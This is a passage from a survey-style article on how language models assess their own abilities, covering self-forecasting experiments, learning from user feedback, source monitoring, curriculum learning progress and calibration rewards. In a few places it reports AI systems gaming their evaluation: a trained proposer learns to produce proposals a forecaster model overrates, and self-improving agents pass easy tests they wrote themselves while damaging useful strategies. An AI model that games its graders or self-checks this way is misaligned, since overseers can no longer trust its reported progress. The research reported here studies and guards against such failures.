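$$\frac{a_S - a_F}{2}.$$

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. Perfect choices earn 50 cents an offer.

Profit depends on how cautious a model is as well as how well it distinguishes solvable offers from unsolvable ones, and so does the withdraw delta in Cacioli's battery. A model with an AUROC of 0.76 that accepts 98% of solvable offers and 85% of unsolvable ones earns 6.5 cents an offer. If it becomes more selective after some losses and accepts 69% of solvable offers and 31% of unsolvable ones, it earns 19 cents an offer with the same AUROC.

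The most successful models improved in roughly this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth offer, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 became slightly better at telling which tasks it could do, but it kept accepting nearly as many, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer, with only slight gains in AUROC. Discrimination got worse in several smaller models. Every model's average forecast remained above 50%, although it could do only half the tasks.

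For many of the larger models, acceptance rates fell much further than stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. With equal stakes, a model maximising expected profit should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. A model that accepts only above 70% weights a $1 loss about 2.3 times as heavily as a $1 gain (0.7/0.3). But the models' decisions may instead have corrected for overconfidence that remained in their stated confidence. If tasks that a model rates at 70% succeed only half the time, 70% is the right threshold even for a risk-neutral model.

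The prompt may also have contributed to the change. It told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about and to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence, so models that had failed some contracts may have changed partly because they were following this instruction. A control run with randomly assigned results would show how much the models were learning from their actual record.

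A model could choose well in this experiment without knowing its own particular strengths. Every model had solved one set of tasks and failed the other, so it only had to recognise which tasks are hard for language models in general. A model also gets results only from the contracts it accepts, so one that becomes too cautious never learns which of the declined tasks it could have completed.

### Feedback from unreliable users

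A contractor in that experiment always learned whether its code had passed, but chatbot users often say nothing or approve of a wrong answer. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined what 18 models could learn about themselves from such feedback.

Each session had 50 multiple-choice questions from 20 academic subjects. After every answer, a simulated user responded in ordinary language. The user was an expert in three of the subjects, where it was supposed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In other subjects, it might accept a wrong answer or say that it wasn't sure. At the end of the session, the model or a statistical method had to estimate the model's accuracy in each subject. The score for this profile is one minus the average error:

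$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K}\bigl|\hat p_d - p_d\bigr|,$$

where $K$ is the number of subjects, $\hat p_d$ is the estimated accuracy in subject $d$ and $p_d$ is the actual accuracy. Here is an invented example with three subjects.

| | Biology | Physics | Law | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 70% | 50% | |
| Profile 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.87 |
| Profile 2 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0.70 |

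Profile 1 scores higher but gives a user no reason to check law answers more carefully than biology answers. Profile 2 is 30 points too low in every subject but gets the differences between subjects exactly right. Systems A and B differ in the same way. Yin and colleagues therefore also report a shape error, calculated by removing the average bias before comparing the profiles. It is 0.13 for Profile 1 and 0 for Profile 2.

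#### Why one average often wins

A program turned the users' comments into positive and negative labels, and five statistical methods estimated accuracy from those labels. The method that gave every subject the same overall average had the highest fidelity for 14 of the 18 models.

Lack of feedback explains most of this. The program found a clear verdict for only 5% to 16% of answers, or at most about eight per session, and most of these verdicts were in the user's three subjects. In a subject with no verdicts, methods that treat subjects separately mostly leave the estimate at its starting value of 50%. If the model is right 93% of the time in that subject, the error is 43 points. The overall average uses verdicts from every subject and adds one positive and one negative verdict to the count. If seven of a session's eight verdicts are positive, it is therefore 8/10, and applying 80% to every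 subject reduces the error to 13 points. For GPT-5.5, which answered 92.8% of questions correctly, the overall average had a fidelity of 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.61 for the four other methods.

The exceptions fit this explanation. Three were the weakest models, with accuracies from 42% to 61%, so the starting value of 50% was already close. The fourth, Qwen-Max, looked much less accurate in the labelled answers than it was, because the program had missed many of its users' confirmations, such as "that was accurate". With a program that understood more of the comments, the overall average did best for only 11 models.

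Missing feedback lowered fidelity more than wrong feedback did. When Yin and colleagues combined all of a model's sessions, counting the labels in each subject gave an average fidelity of 0.852. Correcting every wrong label raised it to 0.886. Adding the missing labels as well raised it to 1, as it must when the count includes every correct result.

The models' own estimates were often better than the statistical ones, but not because they learned from the sessions. Yin and colleagues asked each model for one profile without any history and another based on a shortened record of the questions and feedback. The profile without the history was more accurate for 15 of the 18 models, and average fidelity was 0.747 without the history and 0.674 with it.

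Without the history, 11 models underestimated their average accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was right 93% of the time, underestimated its accuracy by 68 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its accuracy by 25. Models' overconfidence about single answers doesn't always carry over to their estimates for whole subjects.

#### Repeating a score and working it out

Yin and colleagues also gave each model its true accuracy in every subject and asked it to report those figures. All 18 models did so perfectly, which required only copying numbers from the context.

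Three models then received a harder version, in which they had to work out the accuracy figures from 398 questions with a correct label for each answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a fidelity of 0.995 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.989, but Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.835, less than the 0.867 it would have scored by using the overall average for every subject. Correctly stating a benchmark score from its documentation is therefore little evidence that an agent could discover its weak subjects from its own record.

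Wrong labels make the inference harder in a predictable way. If 30% of labels flip at random, a subject with true accuracy $p$ appears to have an accuracy of

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.$$

With 30% of the labels flipped, an accuracy of 95% looks like 68%, while 60% looks like 54%, so the distortion is greatest for strong models. GPT-5.5's fidelity fell to 0.715. Qwen2.5-7B's rose to 0.886, perhaps because the noise happened to offset its own errors. A system that knew the error rate could recover its true accuracy, since (0.68 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.95. In practice, it would have to work out how reliable its users are from the same comments.

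An accurate profile of past answers may still predict future ones poorly. In a separate test of six small Qwen models, the researchers used four questions per subject to predict accuracy on the next four. A single overall average had the lowest error for three models, and a subject-by-subject method had the lowest for the other three. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 75%, its score on only four questions has a standard error of about 22 points, so only large differences between subjects would be worth modelling separately.

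### Who supplied the information

An agent can lose track of where information came from. For example, a chatbot might make up a delivery date early in a conversation and later treat it as the customer's request. The date would then seem not to need checking, because it appears to have come from the customer.

Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for deciding whether a remembered item came from the outside world or from one's own mind. In one common test, participants see some word pairs in full. For others, they see only the first word and think of the second themselves. Later, they say whether they saw or produced each second word. According to a theory by Johnson and Raye, memories of things people perceived contain more sensory detail, while memories of things they imagined contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. People usually do well above chance on such tests,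 but they often mistake words they imagined for words they saw.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave a version of this test to six open-weight models (four variants of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4). The model either copied a second word from the prompt or produced its own. It then judged where the word had come from and rated its confidence.

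In the first experiment, the models judged the source of each word immediately after it appeared. All six correctly identified every word they had produced. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9%, for the smallest Gemma model in one condition, to 100%. Perfect accuracy on produced words is not very informative by itself, because a model that always answered that it had produced the word would achieve it too.

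Some of the mistakes began when models failed to copy the supplied word. The smallest Gemma model wrote a different word 63.2% of the time when it had to do the whole task in one reply. In those cases, it is unclear who supplied the word, since the recorded word is the model's own. When models copied the word correctly, most identified its source nearly every time.

The second experiment was closer to the human test. The models went through a whole block of word pairs before judging any sources. In half the runs, feedback after each response showed whether it was correct.

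| Average accuracy | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words the prompt supplied | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Words the model produced | 38.5% | 56.7% |
| Both kinds together | 57.4% | 56.6% |

Ranjan and colleagues describe the result without feedback as a reversal, because the models identified supplied words correctly more often than words they had produced. Most of this reversal seems to come from a bias toward answering "supplied". The models gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of the words they had produced. Without feedback, most models had a $d'$ near zero, meaning they could hardly tell the two kinds apart. Feedback removed the bias on average but did not make the judgments more accurate overall.

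Some models differed from the average in odd ways. Llama 3.3 was good at the task even without feedback, with a $d'$ of 2.0 in the shorter sessions. With feedback, its $d'$ rose to 2.3, but the AUROC of its confidence fell to 0.34, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The fall came from differences in its confidence between supplied and produced words, since among supplied words alone its confidence became a better guide to whether it was right. The smallest Gemma model reversed its answers when given feedback, with a $d'$ of about −1, which means it could partly tell the sources apart but gave the wrong label.

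These failures may not resemble human forgetting. The conversation showed which words the prompt had supplied, so a model that could still read all of it needed only to refer back to the text. However, the researchers left the software's context limit at its default. If a long session exceeded that limit, the model may have lost access to the earliest pairs. The six models also date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

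### Matching the check to the source

Knowing where a claim came from helps someone decide how to check it. Suppose a coding agent reports that a login service times out after 30 seconds. The agent may have read this in a settings file, recalled it from training as the usual value for the service's library, or inferred it from the timing of two error messages.

If the agent read the figure, the engineer can find the line in the file, then check that the service uses that file. If the agent recalled it, there may be nothing in the project to confirm it. Asking the model again is a weak check, because it can give the same wrong answer each time. The documentation for the installed version would be better. If the agent inferred the figure, it could be wrong even if both error messages are genuine, for instance if the service retried in between. The engineer would need to examine that step in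 the reasoning, or run the service and time it.

Many claims combine information from several sources. The settings file may contain only "timeout = 30", and the agent may be relying on memory for the fact that the library counts in seconds. If it is 99% sure of the number and 80% sure of the unit, it can't be more than 80% sure that both are right. Rereading the file would hardly help, but looking up the unit could resolve the doubt. If the agent reports that the whole claim came from the file, it directs the engineer to check the file instead of the unit.

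Ordinary software can catch some of these mistakes. A log records which text came from the user, a file or the model, and a program can search it for a line the agent claims to have read. The log can't reliably show whether the model recalled a claim or inferred it, because the model generates both as text and may not write down the steps it used. Ranjan and colleagues' test doesn't cover that distinction either. In a suitable test, the model would see a mix of facts it demonstrably learned in training and conclusions it could reach only by combining new premises, and would label each as recalled or inferred.

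## Measuring learning progress during training

Training can change a model's ability on many tasks at once, including some it isn't practising. A model that chooses what to practise needs to track which of its abilities are changing.

### Competence and absolute learning progress

A learner's competence on a goal is its current probability of achieving it. Let $C_t(g)$ be its competence on goal $g$ after $t$ training attempts. Ideally, the learner would know how much the next $N$ attempts will add, but nobody can measure that in advance, so most methods use recent change instead. Absolute learning progress (ALP) is the size of that change:

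$$\text{ALP}_t(g) = \bigl|C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model is learning a text game with three goals.

| Goal | Earlier competence | Current competence | Current error rate | ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the water | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Grow a carrot | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Grow a carrot with no water available | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The learner should practise growing carrots with water, the only goal on which it is improving. If it chose the goal with the highest error rate, it would spend all its time on the impossible one.

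Some methods instead choose goals of intermediate difficulty, which works in this case. But if success at a goal depends on a coin toss, the agent's competence stays at 50% however long it practises, and this rule keeps selecting that goal. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) refines the rule by measuring difficulty only after the agent has had several attempts to adapt, so a goal counts as too hard only if the agent still fails at the end.

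### The cost of measuring progress directly

The obvious way to measure progress is to pause training and test the learner on every goal. With 25,000 goals and 20 attempts at each, one round takes 500,000 attempts, and each update requires another round.

Even then, the results are noisy. If competence on a goal stays at 50%, two success rates based on 20 attempts each will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average, so the carrot goal's 20-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2.5 points takes 800 attempts per goal in each round.

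An agent can also estimate its learning progress from the results of normal practice alone. This requires no extra attempts, but the estimate for a goal goes out of date while the agent practises others. Experts can reduce the noise by pooling results from similar goals, but this hides differences within each group and requires knowing which goals are alike. Another option is to train a network to predict results on goals the agent hasn't tried, as Pappalardo did for difficulty.

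### How MAGELLAN works

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) estimates competence from the wording of a goal. The paper tests the method in Little-Zoo, a text world where water makes seeds grow, grown plants feed baby herbivores, and grown herbivores feed baby carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a list of the objects present. "Grow lion" is possible with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, but impossible without the seed. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible and only about 30 involved growing a carnivore, which takes at least ten actions.

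The agent was a small language model, Flan-T5, that learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success. A second copy of the model, with its own trainable weights, estimated competence. The method repeats five steps:

1. The estimator reads a goal, including the objects present, and outputs a probability of success.
2. An older saved version of the estimator reads the same goal. Its output serves as the past competence.
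3. The size of the difference between the two outputs is the estimated ALP.
4. A program picks goals in proportion to their ALP, except for a share that it picks at random. This share falls from 100% to 20% as training goes on.
5. The agent attempts the chosen goal, and the outcome helps train both the agent and the estimator.

Training the estimator brings similar goals closer together in its internal representation. Success at growing a carrot can therefore raise the estimate for growing a tomato, even if the agent has never tried to grow one.

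Within 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach 90% success on all four kinds of achievable goal. Choosing goals at random and tracking each goal separately both fell short. An agent that tracked expert-defined groups learned faster, because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group that it could easily avoid.

MAGELLAN estimated competence about as accurately as methods that used expert-defined groups of goals, and it needed no extra test attempts. However, Gaven and colleagues compared averages over whole groups, so their results provide little evidence about accuracy on individual goals.

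The estimates were also tested on goals not used in training. The table shows the average gap between estimated and actual success rates during training.

| Kind of unseen goal | MAGELLAN | Goals tracked separately | Expert-defined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

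The method that tracks goals separately scored a perfect 0.00 only because it gives every unseen goal an estimate of zero and the agent trained with it never learned to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN's agent did learn to grow them, but MAGELLAN overestimated how well that skill would carry over to new carnivore goals.

MAGELLAN's estimator learns from goals and outcomes, which an outside observer could also record, so its success is not evidence of privileged access. In one variant, Gaven and colleagues based the estimates on the representation the agent had developed for acting. Agents trained this way did worse and never mastered the task of growing carnivores.

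### Forgetting and false progress

Absolute learning progress (ALP) is the same whether competence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 or rises from 0.6 to 0.9. This is deliberate, because methods based on ALP treat a recent decline as a sign that more practice may help, as *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) explains. More practice can restore a forgotten skill. But if practising each of two goals erodes the other, the learner can keep alternating between them, with high ALP on both and no overall gain in competence. Checking whether training is working therefore requires looking at the direction of the changes as well as their size.

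When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals in Little-Zoo late in training, agents that chose goals at random or tracked each goal separately also became less successful, and did not recover within 50,000 attempts. Agents using MAGELLAN kept a high success rate.

An error in the competence estimates cancels out of ALP if it is the same at both times, for example 10 points too high. But if the error changes, ALP can show progress that never happened. MAGELLAN's estimates were all around 0.5 at the start of training, and those for impossible goals fell towards zero as the estimator learned that these goals always fail. That fall would produce an ALP of up to 0.5, although the agent had learned nothing about those goals. The false signal disappears once the older saved version of the estimator has also learned that the goals are impossible.

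An error can last longer when the estimator rates a possible goal as impossible. Both versions of the estimator then output almost zero, so the goal appears to show no progress and gets little of the practice that could correct the error. MAGELLAN's estimator misjudged a few carnivore goals in this way. Choosing some goals at random helps, but when random choices make up only 20% of attempts, they select a carnivore goal about once in 4,000 attempts.

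### When past progress is a poor guide

Even an accurate record of past progress can be a poor guide to what to practise next. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that it describes earlier versions of the learner and gives no basis for choosing among goals the learner has never achieved. It also leaves out how practising one goal affects other goals.

Before training began, researchers had a language model judge which of 256 goals in the survival game Craftax would help with which others, and which goals would show that the agent was ready for a harder one. They combined these judgments with absolute learning progress (ALP). When the only aim was to place a furnace, the agent's final success rate was 79% with the combined method and 0% with ALP alone. The comparison gives the combined method an advantage, because ALP alone gave the agent no reason to prefer one preparatory goal over another.

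The gains were smaller when all 256 goals counted equally. An agent that could reuse learned skills as subroutines reached an average success rate of 31.3% with the language model's judgments and 25.5% without them. For an agent that couldn't reuse skills this way, the judgments sped up early learning but made little difference by the end.

### Forecasting the gain from a training run

The language model in the Craftax experiment predicted how another system would learn, and language models can also forecast the training of other language models. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and had them predict the rest. On the paper's skill score, 0 means a forecast was no better than assuming the last observed value would stay the same, and 1 means it was perfect.

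On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. Language models were much less useful for spotting runs that would fail. When allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, they caught 36% of failures, while a simpler classifier that used statistics of the curve caught 41%.

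Descriptions helped most when they contained information that the early curve did not. In one experiment, a code change froze part of the model in some runs, but only after the part of the curve that the forecasters saw. When told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict the gains from proposed experiments before they were run. Across five research settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.51 without records of past experiments and 0.77 with them. Records helped more than extra reasoning. In one setting, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89.

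These forecasts are useful for deciding which experiments to run, but they are not examples of a model monitoring its own learning. They come from a model separate from the one in training, and another observer could use the same records. The forecaster need not be a language model that can describe its reasoning. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts fine-tuning results from features of the dataset and a short trial run. Across more than 1,300 runs on a single model, its predictor outperformed extrapolation from early results.

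Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models for this task, the models' predictions improved, but their behaviour changed too. Blandfort and Pawar therefore argue that researchers should measure the behaviour again after fine-tuning and compare the predictions with the new results.

### Do self-improving agents need to monitor their learning?

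Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that an agent can keep improving across many kinds of task only if it helps direct its own learning by assessing its abilities, choosing what and how to learn, and judging whether its learning methods work. They call this process intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions and extrinsic when people build them into a fixed procedure.

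Fixed training procedures may fail for two reasons. First, tasks change. For example, fine-tuning a model on its correct answers is of little use when nobody can check the answers. Second, the agent may outgrow the procedure, for instance when its ability to solve problems improves faster than its ability to evaluate its solutions. But in that case, relying more on the agent's own judgment could also make matters worse, because its evaluations are already the weak point.

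Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, an agent that learned skills in the game Minecraft. It kept track of what it could do, proposed its next tasks and outperformed a curriculum designed by experts. This supports letting an agent choose its practice, but Voyager never revised how it learned. They accept that their case studies are preliminary and call for systematic tests. They also favour sharing the work between people and agents, because an agent left entirely to itself could get stuck or develop in harmful directions.

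Other systems rely on outside evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes it, generates modified versions of a coding agent and evaluates them on benchmarks, so the agent doesn't need to judge reliably whether it has improved. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends this system so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces its successors. This is closer to what Liu and van der Schaar propose, and it shows that an agent can control how it learns without judging the results itself.

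Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a clearer test of outside evaluation in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the training of other models, using GPT-6 Sol's forecasts of the gains as rewards. GPT-6 Sol, which had a fixed set of 100 past experiments to draw on, at first ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 37%, below chance, by the end of a longer training run, because Qwen had learned to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated.

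Lin and colleagues prevented this by periodically running some of the highest-rated proposals and giving GPT-6 Sol the measured results. With this correction, its ranking accuracy was still 61% at the end. Before the correction, it had predicted that one optimiser change would improve the model, but the change made it worse. That change's share of Qwen's proposals for that model family grew from 30% to 79% when the records stayed fixed, but fell to 8% when the new results were added. A learner can therefore use forecasts most of the time and still improve, as long as real experiments keep correcting them.

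Agents that write their own tests can also misjudge their progress. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), weaker agents often damaged useful strategies they had partly discovered, but still passed the easy tests they had written. Stronger agents were more stable but could still misjudge their performance when conditions changed. The paper concludes that reliable improvement needs an outside test that the agent can't write, see or directly optimise for.

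That conclusion may be too strong for improvement within a single task. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an evaluator use tools to inspect an agent's files and surroundings, then used its findings to revise how both the agent and the evaluator worked. Without outside feedback or any change to the weights, the method beat the strongest comparable methods by 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. The evaluator could collect new evidence about the work, which an agent cannot do just by rereading its own report.

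Liu and van der Schaar's case is therefore stronger for choosing what to practise than for judging whether practice has worked. MAGELLAN separates these tasks. Its estimator predicts where practice will help, while the game determines whether each attempt succeeded.

An outside check can also fail without anyone noticing. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that used a language model to score the diversity of training data before fine-tuning. In 9 of 37 configurations, the score was the same however unbalanced the data were. The platform's developers had assumed the check worked because it always returned a score. The paper proposes testing a check by removing the property it is supposed to measure and seeing whether the score changes.

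## Training a system to report calibrated confidence

Developers train many reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the models when they answer correctly. This training raises accuracy but can worsen overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got more than half of the problems wrong.

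### Why rewarding correct answers isn't enough

If a model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence it reports doesn't affect its reward. With a 40% chance of being right, it receives 0.4 on average whether it reports 40% confidence or 90%. Declining to answer earns 0, the same as a mistake, so a guess can only help. This reward therefore provides no incentive to express doubt and doesn't correct the model's confidence reports if they drift upwards.

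This reward allows extreme confidence but doesn't require it, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns as much as one that puts it all on a single correct response. Ma and colleagues therefore aren't quite right that every optimal model puts all its probability on one response, which is their reason for calling overconfidence a structural result of the reward.

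### Adding the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a proper scoring rule to the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

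The table shows what a model with a 40% chance of being right can expect.

| Reported confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |

If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model reports confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The model maximizes this by reporting $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

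With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer earns 0, less than the expected 0.16 for an honest attempt with 40% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that other bounded proper scores can also work, but the logarithmic score does not. With the logarithmic score, the same honest attempt would earn about 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, less than the deliberately wrong answer. An honest attempt would earn more only if its chance of success were above about 65%.

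These results describe the best possible behaviour under the reward, and training may not reach that behaviour. They also don't guarantee discrimination, because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by reporting its overall success rate every time, as System A does.

### Results on single answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. In a separate run, they trained it on mathematics problems. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge the first model's answers.

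| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
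| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but it improved discrimination less. On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but reporting 62% confidence for every answer would have lowered it to about 0.24. The separate judge was better at detecting wrong answers in mathematics, though not on unfamiliar datasets.

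The new reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A later variant, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

### The effect on accuracy

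Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% of problems after ordinary training and 32.8% after RLCR. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems, but accuracy also fell on the 2025 AIME and on a set of programming problems (from 32.0% to 26.7%).

They argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model. If the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, changes that make right answers more common also raise its confidence, which is already too high. They therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a calibration reward only to the confidence report tokens. The target for the report combines the result of that attempt with the success rate over eight attempts at the same problem, which is less noisy than a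 single result.

Separating the rewards gave an average accuracy of 60.8% over five mathematics tests, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and a slightly lower ECE (0.128 against 0.139). This suggests that RLCR lost accuracy mainly because it used one reward for both accuracy and calibration.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

A model can also be trained to report confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes training that mainly rewards this match, which it calls faithful calibration. A model can therefore faithfully report high confidence in a mistake it makes every time. To limit this, the training also rewards accuracy and ordinary calibration.

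The model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its response. Let $F$ be the share of sentences whose confidence is close to the measured consistency. The model also predicts this share, and the accuracy of its prediction $\hat F$ is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

Training compares several responses to the same question. When a response is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies its faithfulness advantage by $1 + Z$. If three of its four sentences have suitable confidence, predicting 75% doubles the advantage, while predicting 25% multiplies it by 1.75.

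Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions from one factual dataset and tested them on ten datasets, scoring faithfulness from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.54 before training, 0.51 after training without the multiplier and 0.83 after training with it. The multiplier helped most on datasets not used for training. It raised the score from 0.75 to 0.85 on the training dataset and from 0.20 to 0.82 on a test of hallucinations. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.60 to 0.77 without the multiplier and to 0.84 with it. Neither model became less accurate after training.

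It is less clear that accurate self-judgment caused the gain. Any multiplier above 1 also gives faithfulness more weight relative to the other rewards, and the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of this extra weight from that of accurate self-judgment. For Llama, consistency also predicted correctness less well with the multiplier (Brier score 0.26) than without it (0.20).

### Learning when to delegate

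In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system, instead of reporting its confidence as a percentage. To determine the right choice, the researchers first have the model attempt each problem five times. The model should solve a science problem itself if at least three attempts succeed, and a mathematics problem if at least one does. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for the right choice and -1 for the wrong one.

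The rule for mathematics is lenient. A model with a 13% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has about a 50% chance of solving it at least once in five, so "solve" can be the right choice under this rule even when a single answer will probably be wrong.

Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct labels. Across six models, fine-tuning on labels alone damaged the ability that the model was supposed to judge, leaving an average of 34% of the original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved all of the original performance on average and usually gave better decisions. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, macro F1, which weights both choices equally and is 1 for a perfect score, rose from 0.51 to 0.80.

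The trained models might have learned only which problems are hard for any model. To check, the researchers tested them on 722 programming problems and measured how often each model, and a separate model, OLMoE, solved each one. Each trained model's decisions correlated with its own success rate after controlling for OLMoE's (partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32), and much more weakly with OLMoE's success rate after controlling for its own (0.04 to 0.09). This is evidence of some model-specific knowledge, but a comparison with a more similar model would be a stricter test, because OLMoE may be a poor guide to which problems are hard for Qwen models in general.

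### Training an agent on its final outcomes

A single answer can be labeled immediately, but an agent's confidence at step 3 has to predict an outcome that may be 30 steps away. Hathidara labels each step with the final outcome of its attempt, 1 or 0, using the several attempts at each task that the agent already makes during training.

At each step, the agent writes an action and its confidence $c$ that the attempt will eventually succeed. One version of the reward for the confidence is

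$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2 + 0.1 \times 4c(1-c) + 0.2e,$$

where $Y$ is the final outcome and $e$ is 1 if the confidence is in the required format. Suppose that two of six attempts at a task succeed. At a step from one of the four failures, a report of 80% earns 0.36 from the Brier part, and a report of 20% earns 0.96. Training then reinforces each step according to how far its attempt's outcome and its own reward exceed the group's averages.

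The middle term keeps reports away from 0% and 100%, but it also biases them. If the true chance of success is $p$, the report with the highest expected reward is $(p + 0.2)/1.4$ rather than $p$. For a step with a 5.7% chance of leading to success, that report is about 18%.

#### Recorded attempts

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded attempts by the untrained agent, separately for the household simulation ALFWorld, the text game TextWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop. The table shows the pooled AUROC on attempts not used for training.

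| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Training raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, though the WebShop result is based on about 20 successful steps. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted outcomes better than the trained confidence did. But some of the gain was independent of these two variables. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance.

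The form of the calibration reward made little difference. In WebShop, six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping intervals, even though some were not proper scores. Without any calibration reward, the AUROC was 0.56.

#### Live attempts

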